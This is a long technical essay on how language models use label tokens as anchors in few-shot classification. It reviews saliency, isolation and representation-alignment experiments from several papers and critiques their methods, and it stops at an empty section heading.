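# Label words as anchors for information flow in few-shot classification

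## Few-shot classification and the anchor hypothesis

Few-shot classification is the sorting of texts into categories on the strength of a handful of labelled examples. A large language model can do it with nothing more than those examples in its prompt. Its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay as they are, and whatever the model gets from the examples it gets while it processes that one prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. A small prompt for judging film reviews might run as follows:

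```
Review: A warm and funny film with a superb cast. Sentiment: Positive
Review: Two hours of dull speeches and bad lighting. Sentiment: Negative
Review: The jokes fall flat and the ending makes no sense. Sentiment:
```

A language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. To use it as a classifier, we compare the probabilities of the permitted labels after the last colon and pick the most probable one, which here should be "Negative".

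The first two lines are demonstrations, each consisting of a review as the input text and a label token, "Positive" or "Negative". *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) calls the colon just before a label the forerunner token. A model predicts each token from the position before it, so it predicts "Positive" at the colon. The third review is the query text, which the model has to label. The last colon is the target position, where the model predicts the answer. It is also a forerunner token, although no label follows it yet. Cho and colleagues write such a prompt as $x_1 s_1 y_1\; x_2 s_2 y_2\; x_q s_q$, where $x$ is a text, $s$ a forerunner token and $y$ a label. The words "Review:" and "Sentiment:" are formatting and repeat on every line.

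With labels like these, a model could do fairly well without any demonstrations, since its training data contained many reviews and many uses of the word "negative". Some experiments remove that shortcut by using arbitrary labels. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) labels a complaint about cold soup "bar" and a description of an evening with old friends "foo". A model that reliably labels further complaints "bar" must have learned the rule from the prompt.

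*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "in-context learning" more broadly, to mean a model's general tendency to predict tokens late in a text better than tokens near its start. Few-shot classification is in-context learning in the narrower sense of performing a specific task from examples.

### How attention carries information between tokens

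The models are decoder-only transformers, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the standard architecture, used by the GPT, Gemini and Claude models. Each token of the prompt has its own vector, which contains hundreds of numbers in a small model and over ten thousand in some large ones. Before the first layer, this vector represents only the token and, in some models, its position in the text. Each layer then adds its output to the vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no computing itself but keeps what each layer adds available to later layers unless one of them deletes it.

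A layer has two parts. Its attention heads, often a few dozen working in parallel, carry information from one position to another. Its feedforward network, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Information about the first review can therefore reach the word "Positive" only through attention.

From the residual stream at each position a head computes a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. It compares the query of position $i$ with the keys of other positions, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in proportion. Lightly adapted from Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the weights $a_{ij}$ and the head's output $o_i$ are

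$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O .$$

Here $d_h$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the matrix $W_O$ maps the weighted sum of values to the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$. The query vector is unrelated to the query text, despite the shared name. Both sums stop at position $i$ because attention is causal, meaning that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

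Because the weights sum to one, a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is a good match. Much of it tends to go to the first token of the prompt, which is therefore called an attention sink. As Elhage and colleagues stress, queries and keys determine where a head reads, while values and $W_O$ separately determine what it copies. A label token could therefore hold one piece of information that makes it easy to find and a different piece that the head copies.

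Some tasks need two attention heads in sequence, and the best-known case is the induction head. Suppose a text contains the name "Ada Lovelace" and, some lines later, "Ada" again, with each name a single token for simplicity. A head in a lower layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the residual stream at "Lovelace" contains information about "Ada". At the second "Ada", a head in a higher layer forms a query vector that matches this information, attends to "Lovelace", and raises the probability of that word as the next token. In general, the sequence [A][B] … [A] leads to [B]. Strictly, only the second head is called an induction head. Olsson and colleagues define it by its behaviour on repeated strings of random tokens, where it attends to the token that followed the earlier match and makes that token more likely. One layer is not enough because, as *On the Emergence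 of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, [B] and the second [A] share no information at the start.

Literal matching is not enough to classify film reviews. The string before the missing label, "Sentiment:", has already appeared twice, once followed by "Positive" and once by "Negative", so a head that matches only this string cannot determine which label should come next. Olsson and colleagues proposed that large models contain a looser version of the same mechanism, in which the earlier passage need only resemble the present one. For reviews, the relevant resemblance is in the opinion expressed, which is spread over a whole sentence. An earlier part of the model therefore has to condense that opinion and put the result where a later head can match it.

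### The two hypotheses

In *Label Words are Anchors* (EMNLP 2023), Wang, Li and colleagues proposed two hypotheses about the role of label tokens. The first is that in shallow layers "label words gather the information of demonstrations" and form representations that deeper layers can use. The second is that in deep layers the model "extracts the information from label words" and bases its answer on that information. They call a label token that plays both roles an anchor.

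In the example, then, heads in the lower layers would carry information about the praise in the first review to the "Positive" token and about the complaint in the second to the "Negative" token. In the higher layers, heads at the last colon would attend to these two tokens, give more weight to the one that fits the third review, and pass its label to the output.

Wang and colleagues call layers near the input "shallow" and layers near the output "deep". Their deep layers include those around the midpoint. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, they count layers 25 to 48 as deep. They give no such range for "shallow". A layer that later studies call "middle" may or may not be deep in their sense.

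The architecture partly determines the order of the two steps. A head in layer 30 takes as input the residual streams that layer 29 produced, so if review content travels through label tokens, a lower layer must gather it there before a higher layer can pass it on. The empirical claims are that the content does travel this way and that each step happens at a particular depth.

The two hypotheses can also fail separately. Label tokens might gather information about their reviews that no later head uses. Or heads at the target position might attend strongly to the label tokens only to identify the permitted answers, without using what those tokens gathered about the reviews. Information could also bypass the label tokens. The last colon can attend directly to the words of the earlier reviews, or to the colons that follow them, and the tokens of the query text can draw on the demonstrations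 and pass the result forward. The hypotheses allow for these routes but hold that most of the information flows through the label tokens, so how much takes other routes is a separate question.

Causal attention makes the label token a natural candidate for an anchor. The words of the first review can't attend to their label because it comes later. The colon can summarize the review, but it also comes before the label. "Positive" is the first position with access to both. Its vector initially contains nothing about the review, so attention has to bring that information in, but a single head can do this in one step.

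As Wang and colleagues note, the state of a label token also does not depend on anything after it. The vectors at "Positive" are the same whether the query text praises a comedy or pans a thriller, so one can compute them once and reuse them for every later query. But whatever the label token stores must therefore serve for any review that might follow. A label token's state can still depend on earlier text. "Negative" comes after the whole first demonstration, so its state may also include information from that demonstration, not just from the second review.

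### Observing a connection and intervening on it

A model may not use a route that is open to it. One way to find out is to observe the model as it runs, by recording attention weights or by training a probe, a small classifier, to recover the review's class from the vector at the label token. Wang and colleagues arrived at their hypotheses through saliency scores. Each score is an attention weight multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, and it estimates how much that connection matters.

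Observing information in a vector doesn't show that the model uses it. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) separates decodability, whether a probe can extract information from a vector, from causal relevance, whether changing the vector changes the model's behavior. Attention weights can also mislead because, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, they leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, so a large weight on a tiny vector has little effect.

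The alternative is to intervene by changing something inside the model and checking the answer. Isolation sets a label token's attention to all earlier tokens to zero in chosen layers, so no review content can enter it in those layers. Ablation removes a connection or a head's output. Gao and Gao replace a head's output with its average over many prompts, which removes the prompt-specific part without forcing the output to zero. Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one place, such as a friendly first review in one and a hostile first review of the same length in the other. The researcher copies an internal vector from the second run into the first. If the answer shifts, that vector carried part of the difference between the prompts.

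Accuracy is a coarse measure of such shifts, because an answer can become much less probable without changing. Gao and Gao therefore use the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, measured in nats. A margin of 2 nats means the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the wrong one.

Intervention results can also be misleading. If two prompts differ only in their label words, one can copy the keys and values at the label positions from one run into the other, in every layer. Every other position then computes exactly what it did in the source run, so the answer changes completely. Gao and Gao point out that this holds for any transformer, so it tests the software but is not evidence about the mechanism. A patch is informative when it covers only some layers, only keys, or only values. A small effect from cutting a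 connection may mean that the connection is unimportant or that the model had another route to the same answer. A large effect is weak evidence without a comparison, so careful studies also cut the same number of randomly chosen connections or heads.

### The models behind the hypotheses

Wang and colleagues took most of their evidence from two models, GPT2-XL with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. They used LLaMA-33B for an additional experiment that replaced meaningful labels with the letters A and B, because the two smaller models performed close to chance with those letters. The tasks were to classify film reviews by sentiment, questions by type, news articles by topic and dialogue by emotion, normally with one demonstration per class. The researchers listed the size of the models and the restriction to classification as limitations.

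Later work on newer models still finds that label tokens store information, but it revises much of the rest of the account. Cho and colleagues, who studied Llama 3 and Falcon models, add an earlier step in which the forerunner token encodes the review before the label token takes over the content. Gao and Gao find that Qwen3, SmolLM3 and Llama 3.2 models write information to the label tokens in the middle layers, which are further from the input than the word "shallow" suggests. They also connect label tokens with the largely separate research on task vectors, which are compact internal representations of a whole task.

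## What attention saliency shows about the flow of information

Wang and colleagues drew their hypotheses from saliency scores for every pair of tokens in every layer of GPT2-XL. A high score from "warm" to "Positive" in layer 3 would mean that the model's loss should change noticeably if "Positive" could no longer attend to "warm" in that layer. Cutting the connections one at a time would take a separate run of the model for each, but the gradient gives an estimate for all of them after one forward and backward pass.

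### The saliency matrix and its three averages

In layer $l$, the saliency matrix has the entries

$$I_l(i,j) = \Bigl| \sum_h a^{(h)}_{ij}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a^{(h)}_{ij}} \Bigr| .$$

Here $a^{(h)}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$ in head $h$ of that layer. $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the prompt, which for classification is the negative log-probability of the correct label at the last colon. The entry $I_l(i,j)$ scores the flow of information from token $j$ to token $i$, because token $i$ attends to token $j$.

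The product of weight and gradient comes from a first-order Taylor expansion. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, so setting a weight $a$ to zero should change the loss by about $-a\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial a$. Summing over heads estimates the effect of cutting the connection in the whole layer while every other weight stays the same. Suppose one head attends from "Positive" to "warm" with weight 0.5 and gradient −0.8, and another with weight 0.2 and gradient +0.5. The products are −0.4 and +0.1, which sum to −0.3, and the score is the absolute value, 0.3. Taking absolute values before summing would give 0.5. Wang and colleagues report in a footnote that this second version gives very similar results.

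Either way the sign is gone. A connection that helps the correct label gets the same score as one that harms it equally.

To summarize a whole matrix, Wang and colleagues sort its entries into three sets. With label tokens at positions $p_1, \dots, p_C$ and the target position at $q$, these are

$$C_{wp} = \{(p_k, j) : j < p_k\}, \qquad C_{pq} = \{(q, p_k)\}, \qquad C_{ww} = \{(i,j) : j < i\} \setminus (C_{wp} \cup C_{pq}).$$

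$S_{wp}$ is the mean of $I_l$ over $C_{wp}$ and measures the flow from earlier tokens into label tokens. $S_{pq}$ is the mean over $C_{pq}$ and measures the flow from label tokens to the target position. $S_{ww}$ is the mean over all remaining pairs and serves as a benchmark.

This example uses a film-review prompt cut down to six tokens: "warm", "Positive", "dull", "Negative", "flat" and the last colon. The invented scores below, in thousandths, could come from a shallow layer. Each row is a token that attends, and each column is a token it attends to.

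| | warm | Positive | dull | Negative | flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 8 | | | | |
| **dull** | 1 | 1 | | | |
| **Negative** | 1 | 1 | 6 | | |
| **flat** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| **last colon** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The rows of the two label tokens contain four entries, so $S_{wp} = (8+1+1+6)/4 = 4$. The last colon attends to the label tokens with scores 1 and 2, so $S_{pq} = 1.5$. The other nine entries add up to 9, so $S_{ww} = 1$. The flow into label tokens is therefore the largest of the three in this layer.

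These are averages per connection, so a group with a high average can still have a small total. In the table, the nine background pairs together have three times the saliency of the two pairs in $C_{pq}$, although their average is lower. The difference in the number of pairs is far larger in real prompts. For the news-topic task, Wang and colleagues report 151 tokens for the demonstrations and 37 for the text to be classified. A prompt of 188 tokens has 17,578 pairs, and only four of them run from a label token to the target position.

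$S_{wp}$ also covers more than its usual description, the flow from the text of a demonstration to its label. It includes connections to the label from every earlier token, including the colon before the label and all of the previous demonstrations. According to *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, that colon represents the review better than the label token does, and a connection from the colon counts towards $S_{wp}$ just as one from "warm" does. If a label occurs twice, the connection from its second occurrence to its first also counts. Gao and Gao found sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 of Qwen3-4B that make this connection, and these heads detect that a label has repeated, regardless of the reviews' content. A high $S_{wp}$ therefore shows that information entering the label tokens affects the answer, but not that this information is the opinion in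 the review.

### The change with depth

Wang and colleagues computed the three averages for GPT2-XL on four datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), TREC (questions), AGNews (news articles) and EmoC (dialogues). Each prompt had one demonstration per class. They sampled 1,000 test examples and averaged the results over five random seeds.

The same pattern appeared on all four datasets. In shallow layers, $S_{wp}$ was high and $S_{pq}$ was low. $S_{wp}$ then declined gradually, and in deep layers $S_{pq}$ became the largest of the three. Both usually exceeded $S_{ww}$. The curves looked much the same with two demonstrations per class, or twelve in total for TREC's six question types.

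We would expect this pattern if label tokens first gather information and then pass it on, but some of it would also appear in a model that did neither.

The loss depends only on the prediction at the last colon. In the last layer, attention from "Positive" to "warm" changes the vector at "Positive", but no later layer can carry that change to the colon. The gradient is therefore exactly zero, and so is $S_{wp}$, as they would be in a transformer with random weights. One layer lower, the connection can affect the loss by only one route, with content entering the label token in layer 47 of GPT2-XL and reaching the last colon in layer 48. There are more routes from lower layers. So $S_{wp}$ has to reach zero in the last layer, and part of its decline before that may come from the architecture. It is hard to tell from the curves alone how large that part is.

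The benchmark $S_{ww}$ corrects for this only in part, because most of its entries are also zero in the last layer. Suppose that in the last layer of the invented example the colon's row is 1, 6, 0, 8 and 3. Every other row must be zero, so $S_{pq} = 7$ and $S_{ww} = 4/9$, a ratio of nearly sixteen. But six of the nine background entries had to be zero. Comparing the label tokens only with the three other tokens that the colon attends to, whose average is 4/3, lowers the ratio to about five. In the 188-token news prompt, only about one background pair in a hundred can be nonzero in the last layer. Wang and colleagues also plot the averages as relative sizes within each layer, so a forced decline in one of them makes the others look larger.

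A copy of the model with random weights would be a useful control, since any decline it showed could not come from learning. Another control would be to compare the flow into label tokens with the flow into ordinary words in the demonstrations, because both lose their effect as fewer layers remain.

The low $S_{pq}$ in shallow layers is harder to explain by the architecture, because the last colon can attend to the label tokens from the first layer on, and this can affect the answer. In the first layer, though, the vector at "Positive" does not yet contain any information from the review, so the colon could not get the review's opinion from it. The architecture also does not explain why $S_{wp}$ is higher than $S_{ww}$ in shallow layers, since many layers remain in which either kind of connection could matter.

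Gao and Gao locate the writing in the middle layers of newer models, while the saliency curves for GPT2-XL point to shallow layers. The difference between the models may be the whole explanation. But the saliency measure is poorly suited to deciding between shallow and middle layers. The architecture forces it to fall to zero at the top, so it can favour earlier layers even if the model does most of the relevant work later.

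### Attention as a predictor of the model's answer

For deep layers, Wang and colleagues added a second measure that uses no gradient. In each layer, they summed the attention from the last colon to each label token across all heads. They then treated these sums as classifier scores and checked how well the sums predicted the label the model chose, whether or not that label was correct.

The paper uses AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For the label "Positive", this is the probability that a random prompt the model labelled "Positive" has higher attention to the "Positive" token than a random prompt it labelled "Negative". A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ordering. For example, if the attention is 0.30 and 0.22 in two prompts labelled "Positive", and 0.25 and 0.10 in two labelled "Negative", the "Positive" prompt has the higher attention in three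 of the four possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75.

The paper uses this measure for two reasons. First, doubling all four weights would leave it unchanged, which is useful because raw attention leaves out the size of the vectors it multiplies and may be off by a constant factor. Second, GPT2-XL can choose some labels much more often than others, which would distort a simpler measure such as accuracy.

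The AUC-ROC, averaged over the four datasets, came close to 0.8 in the deep layers of both GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The experiment with LLaMA-33B used the arbitrary labels A and B, with eight demonstrations per class, and reached 83.0% accuracy. Attention in deep layers again predicted the output better than attention in shallow ones.

To sum up the layers, Wang and colleagues defined a cumulative share. For a model with $N$ layers it is

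$$R_l = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{l} (\mathrm{AUCROC}_i - 0.5)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\mathrm{AUCROC}_i - 0.5)} .$$

If a four-layer model had values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, the excesses over chance would be 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, and $R_l$ would be 0, 0.14, 0.57 and 1. In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, $R_l$ stayed near zero in the shallow layers and rose mainly in the middle and later ones.

This makes it easier to see where the correlation builds up, but $R_l$ adds no information to the separate values. It always ends at 1, however weak the correlation, and excesses of 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.03 would give the same curve. Wang and colleagues overstate what $R_l$ measures when they describe it as the contribution of the first $l$ layers to the prediction. If an earlier layer has already determined the label, twenty later layers that attend to that label would each still add to $R_l$.

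The same scenario is the main problem with the AUC-ROC itself. The attention of the last colon depends on its residual stream, which by the deep layers may already contain a tentative answer. A query vector computed from that answer could match the corresponding label token, so attention would predict the output without having produced it. Gao and Gao report that when the labels are meaningful words such as "animal" and "food", dozens of extra heads in Qwen3-4B help to carry the answer, and the strongest of them put 0.4 to 0.7 of their attention on label tokens that match it. When the labels are arbitrary symbols, they find that these heads attend in the same way but have little effect on the answer. The heads could therefore score well on AUC-ROC in both settings. A saliency score is better here, because the gradient should be small where a head has little effect.

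### What a local estimate leaves out

That advantage depends on how well the gradient approximates the effect of removing the connection. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but removing a connection is often a large change.

The loss function causes part of the trouble, because it barely responds to small changes in the margin when the model is confident and correct. Suppose the model gives the correct label, "Negative", a probability of 99% and "Positive" 1%, a margin of about 4.6 nats, and a single connection contributes 6 nats to the margin in proportion to its weight. Removing that connection would reduce the margin to −1.4, flip the answer, and raise the loss by about 1.6. But at 99% the loss changes by only 0.01 per nat, so the connection's saliency score is 0.06. On a second prompt, where the model gives the correct label 60%, a connection that contributes half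 a nat scores 0.2, more than three times as high, although removing it would raise the loss much less.

Averages over many test examples therefore give more weight to prompts on which the model was unsure or wrong. With one demonstration per class, GPT2-XL labelled 61.28% of the SST-2 reviews correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing, and 15.44% of the EmoC dialogues, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four emotions. The EmoC curves therefore mostly show how the model arrived at wrong answers. They can still be accurate as a description of information flow, but it would be useful to have the same curves for a model that does the task well.

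The later layers of the network are not linear either. Gao and Gao multiplied the output of three heads that read label tokens in Qwen3-4B, which is equivalent to multiplying those heads' attention weights at the last position. On prompts with rare words as labels, doubling the output raised the margin by 0.40 nats, but multiplying it by eight pushed the margin below its starting level. A gradient taken at normal strength would have predicted a steady rise.

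The effects of different heads can also cancel. Besides the heads that copy matching labels to the output, Gao and Gao found about two dozen that push against the most recent label, some of them in the same layers. If heads of both kinds attend to the same label token, their products have opposite signs. Wang and colleagues' main formula adds these products before taking the absolute value, so the total can be small even when both kinds of head matter a great deal. Taking the absolute value for each head avoids the cancellation but overstates the effect of removing the connection from all the heads at once.

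Some researchers are sceptical of gradient-based and attention-based methods in general. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a study of which steps in a model's written reasoning matter, argues that these methods have failed sanity checks and lack causal evidence for the importance they assign. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces a model's output back to passages in a long prompt, reports that gradients can be very noisy and gave sub-optimal results. It tested a method that sums the sizes of gradients with respect to the input tokens, so the result applies only indirectly to a score for attention connections. *GRAIL* (2026) uses a product of gradient and activation to decide which tokens should count more in training. It describes this method only as a first-order approximation that takes little compute, and warns that attention weights alone do not reliably indicate causal effect.

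The gap between saliency and attention may be smaller in practice than this warning suggests. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) compared maps of the two on reasoning problems that a model had answered correctly or incorrectly, and found them similar enough to recommend attention as an approximate substitute for saliency. But the comparison set attention to the first token to zero to make the maps readable. That token is usually the attention sink, where we would most expect a large attention weight to have little effect. And if the two maps are nearly the same, most of the objections to inferring importance from attention also apply to saliency maps.

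### Saliency maps after GPT2-XL

Researchers have nevertheless applied Wang and colleagues' formula to newer models, mostly for purposes other than studying few-shot labels. *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* (2026) applies it unchanged to a fine-tuned language model that assigns a safety level to a scene. *METER* (2026), a test of causal reasoning about a given text, takes the absolute value for each head. It also generalizes the averages to the mean saliency from any segment of the prompt to any other. $S_{pq}$ is the case where the first segment is the label tokens and the second is the last colon.

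*Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) maps the flow between steps of a model's written reasoning with a different formula. It scores the attention at each position against the loss on the token generated there, whereas Wang and colleagues use a single loss at the end of the prompt. Since every position has its own loss, the scores don't have to vanish in the last layer. For label tokens, however, these scores would measure the wrong thing. The token after "Positive" in a prompt is a line break, so the row for "Positive" would estimate which earlier words help predict a line break. A label token can gather information about an opinion that has no bearing on that prediction and is useful only at the last colon, many tokens later.

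The closest repetition of the original measurement is in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, where Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed the saliency matrix for LLaMA-7B on two tasks. The model had to name the capital of a country in one, and classify strings of random letters as short (0) or long (1) in the other, a rule it could only get from the demonstrations. In layer 14, which they took as representative of the middle layers, the highest scores in both tasks were for the flow from the answers in the demonstrations to the last token of the prompt. This agrees with the high $S_{pq}$ that Wang and colleagues found from around the midpoint of GPT2-XL onwards. However, a single layer cannot confirm the shift with depth, and the result doesn't cover the flow into the label tokens.

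The scores rose from the first demonstration to the last in the capitals task, but showed no such trend in the string-length task. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model can learn the capitals task from one demonstration, whereas all the demonstrations help determine the boundary between short and long strings.

They then used the map to choose where to intervene. They copied the vectors at the answer positions, one layer at a time, from a normal prompt into a prompt with random answers. Copying them in the middle layers restored much of the lost performance. On strings of the letters a and b, accuracy reached 66%, compared with 78% for the normal prompt and 50% for guessing.

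*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) also uses saliency to form a hypothesis and then tests it by blocking attention. It studies how a probe can detect from a model's internal state that the model's answer is false. The saliency of the flow from the question to the answer had two peaks across the samples. One peak was near zero, so detection hardly depended on that flow for a substantial subset of samples, while it depended on the flow strongly for the rest. The hypothesis is that the two peaks reflect two separate mechanisms. An average over all samples would have hidden the split. The curves for GPT2-XL are such averages, so they don't show whether the model relies on label tokens in every prompt or heavily in some and hardly at all in others.

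## How demonstration content is written into label tokens

Saliency scores suggest that label tokens gather information from the demonstrations, but they can't show that the model's predictions depend on it. Wang and colleagues tested this by cutting the label tokens off from the rest of the prompt in a few layers and checking whether the predictions changed. Two later studies traced what information enters the label tokens and by which route, and both place this step in later layers than the original experiment does.

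### Isolating the label tokens

Wang and colleagues isolated every label token in either the first five or the last five layers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In those layers, a label token such as "Positive" can attend only to itself. It attends as usual in all other layers, so isolating it in the first five only delays its access to the review. For comparison, they also isolated randomly chosen non-label words.

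They measured the change in the predictions in two ways. Label loyalty is how often the model chooses the same label with and without isolation. Word loyalty covers the entire vocabulary. It takes the five most probable next tokens without isolation, $V$, and with isolation, $V'$, and computes their Jaccard similarity,

$$J(V, V') = \frac{|V \cap V'|}{|V \cup V'|}.$$

If the two lists share four tokens, they contain six different tokens in total, and the similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. If they share only one, it is 1/9, or 0.11.

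One news article shows why word loyalty is useful. Without isolation, the five most probable next tokens were "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". With the label tokens isolated in the first five layers, they were a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". The model still chose the label "World", because classification compares only the four permitted labels. Label loyalty therefore does not change for this article, while word loyalty is zero.

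Neither measure uses the correct answers. GPT2-XL mislabels most of the EmoC dialogues, so changing a label on that dataset could be an improvement.

Isolating the label tokens in the first five layers changed the predictions considerably. Isolating them in the last five, or isolating non-label words, made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues obtained similar results with two demonstrations per class. They also repeated the test on LLaMA-33B with the labels "A" and "B", which have no meaning related to films, and isolation in the first five layers again had the largest effect.

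### What the first and last layers can show

The small effect of isolation in the last five layers is weak evidence because, as with the saliency scores, few layers remain to carry a change from the label token to the last colon. We would expect isolation to do more damage in the first five layers than in the last five in almost any transformer.

The comparison with non-label words in the first five layers does not have this problem, because both kinds of token have the same number of layers above them. It shows that label tokens depend more on early attention than an average word does, or at least that the answer depends more on label tokens. But an average word is a weak baseline, because many random words will be "the" or "of", and we would not expect much to happen when one of those loses its context. Isolating the same number of colons would have been a harder test.

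The experiment also isolates only the first and last five layers, which leaves most of GPT2-XL, layers 6 to 43, untested. Wang and colleagues varied the number of isolated layers and found that isolating more of the deep layers still had a negligible effect. However, they always started from one end of the model, so they never tested what happens when only a band of middle layers is isolated and the lowest layers work normally. The experiment supports the claim that label tokens need something from the prompt early on, but it does not show that this is the opinion in the review, or that the early layers supply more of it than the middle ones.

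### From the review to the colon

*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* measures the content more directly. Cho and colleagues compared the vectors inside four models, Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Falcon (7 and 40 billion), with sentence vectors from BGE M3, a separate model built to represent the meaning of texts. If the vectors at some token represent the reviews well, reviews with similar BGE M3 vectors should also have similar vectors at that token.

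Their measure of this agreement is called mutual nearest-neighbour kernel alignment. For each of 512 texts, they found the 64 most similar other texts according to the model's vectors at a given token and layer, and the 64 most similar according to BGE M3. With $N_i$ and $N'_i$ for these two sets of neighbours, the score of text $i$ is

$$\mathrm{KA}_i = \frac{|N_i \cap N'_i|}{64},$$

and the alignment is the average over all texts. If the two lists share 32 neighbours, the score is 0.5. Unrelated lists would share about eight by chance, which gives 0.125.

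Of the tokens compared, the colon before the label, called the forerunner token, had the best alignment. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the alignment at the colon rose through layers 0 to 28 and then stayed high. It was also higher when more demonstrations came before the text, so the colon's representation of a review depends partly on the earlier reviews. Without demonstrations, the model represented texts less well when it found them hard to predict, but this relationship disappeared with eight demonstrations.

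The scores at the label tokens need careful interpretation because they are high even at layer 0, before any attention has taken place. At that layer, every positive review has the same vector at its label, the one for the word "positive", so its nearest neighbours are other positive reviews. BGE M3 also tends to group reviews by sentiment. With two equally common labels, both lists of neighbours then come from the same 256 texts, which doubles the agreement expected by chance to 0.25. Despite this higher baseline, Cho and colleagues conclude that label tokens are not satisfactory representations of the review. They present the result as a correction to Wang and colleagues, who did not treat the colon as a separate stage.

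### From the colon to the label

Cho and colleagues tested whether information at the colon reaches the label token by comparing the colon's representation in each layer with the label token's representation one layer higher. They replaced the usual labels with letters so that the words' meanings wouldn't affect the comparison. The alignment rose gradually, then jumped after the encoding at the colon was complete. Because each class still had its own letter, some alignment should remain even without any transfer, so the rise across layers is better evidence of transfer than the amount of alignment in any one layer.

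They then counted the heads that could do the copying, called forerunner token heads. A head counts as one if a label token with $n$ tokens before it gives at least $5/n$ of its attention to the colon, about five times what the colon would get if the head spread its attention evenly. In Llama 3 70B, the number of these heads peaked in the same layers where the colon and the label became more alike.

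The heads copied whether or not the label was correct. When Cho and colleagues replaced "positive" with "negative" after a positive review, the number of heads above the threshold in each layer hardly changed. They also found no significant difference between label tokens and other tokens in how strongly each attends to the preceding token. The model seems to have learned in pretraining to copy from each token to the next, as the first head of an induction pair does. A label token receives a summary of its review because of its position, right after a colon that contains one.

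A head can pass this threshold without affecting the answer. In a later experiment, Cho and colleagues found that cutting the connection from colon to label lowers accuracy by only a few points, far less than cutting the connections from the review to its colon. So the colons matter, but the step from colon to label may matter less than the diagram suggests. Either the model can answer without the copied content, or the label tokens can also get it directly from the review.

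Cho and colleagues argue that label tokens don't collect information directly from the reviews. They tested prompts in which no demonstration has the correct label for the query text. When they blocked the flow from the reviews to their colons, accuracy fell almost to zero. They argue that this should have done little damage if label tokens collected information directly from the reviews. I don't think that follows, because other tokens, including later colons and the target position, can also attend to the colons. The result shows that the model relies on the colons, but it doesn't rule out that information also enters the label tokens by another path.

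### Label meaning and review content in one vector

A label token needs to keep its own identity when it takes in the review, or a later head could not copy the label. Cho and colleagues tested this with two centroid classifiers. A centroid classifier averages the vectors of the training examples in each class and assigns a new vector to the class with the nearest average:

$$\bar h_y = \frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y} h_i, \qquad \hat y = \arg\min_y \lVert h - \bar h_y \rVert .$$

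One classifier was trained on vectors at the colons and the other on vectors at the label tokens. Both were then applied to label tokens in film-review prompts, some with the correct label and some with the wrong one.

The classifier trained on colon vectors identified the review's sentiment from the label token with high accuracy, even when the label was wrong. Its training data included no label-token vectors, so the two positions must represent sentiment in a similar way. The classifier trained on label tokens had very high accuracy when the label was right and very low accuracy when it was wrong, as we would expect if it simply recognized the label word. The label token therefore contains both the content of the review and the identity of the label, in a form that a simple classifier can separate. In Llama 3 70B, the colon-trained classifier's accuracy declined after layer 35, which Cho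 and colleagues interpret as the point where the colon and label stop sharing a representation.

The same classifier was more accurate at correct labels, and less accurate at wrong labels, than at the colons. Cho and colleagues call this label denoising. They suggest that the directions representing the label's meaning partly overlap with those representing the review's content, so a matching label strengthens the representation of the content and a conflicting one weakens it.

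Simple addition can produce this. Suppose sentiment lies on a single scale, with positive numbers for praise. A mildly favourable review contributes +0.2, the word "positive" contributes +0.3 and the word "negative" contributes −0.3. With the correct label the sum is +0.5, and the classifier identifies the review as positive more easily than from the colon. With the wrong label the sum is −0.1, and the classifier gets it wrong. A rave review contributing +0.8 would still sum to +0.5 with the wrong label, so the classifier would get most strongly worded reviews right.

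Cho and colleagues use this to explain why wrong labels in demonstrations often do less harm than expected. If the word "negative" weakens the praise it follows, a later positive review will match that mislabelled example slightly less well, so the model will be less likely to copy "negative" from it. They also suggest that wrong labels do more harm in larger models because their vectors have more dimensions, which leaves less overlap.

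The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a classifier, not from the model's answers. The classifier may partly be detecting the sentiment of the label word itself, and the experiment doesn't show that a later head is affected in the same way. Arbitrary labels would be a good test. A label like "foo" has no sentiment to add, so the difference between correct and wrong labels should disappear, and models should become more sensitive to mislabelled examples.

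### Exchanging labels and changing sentences

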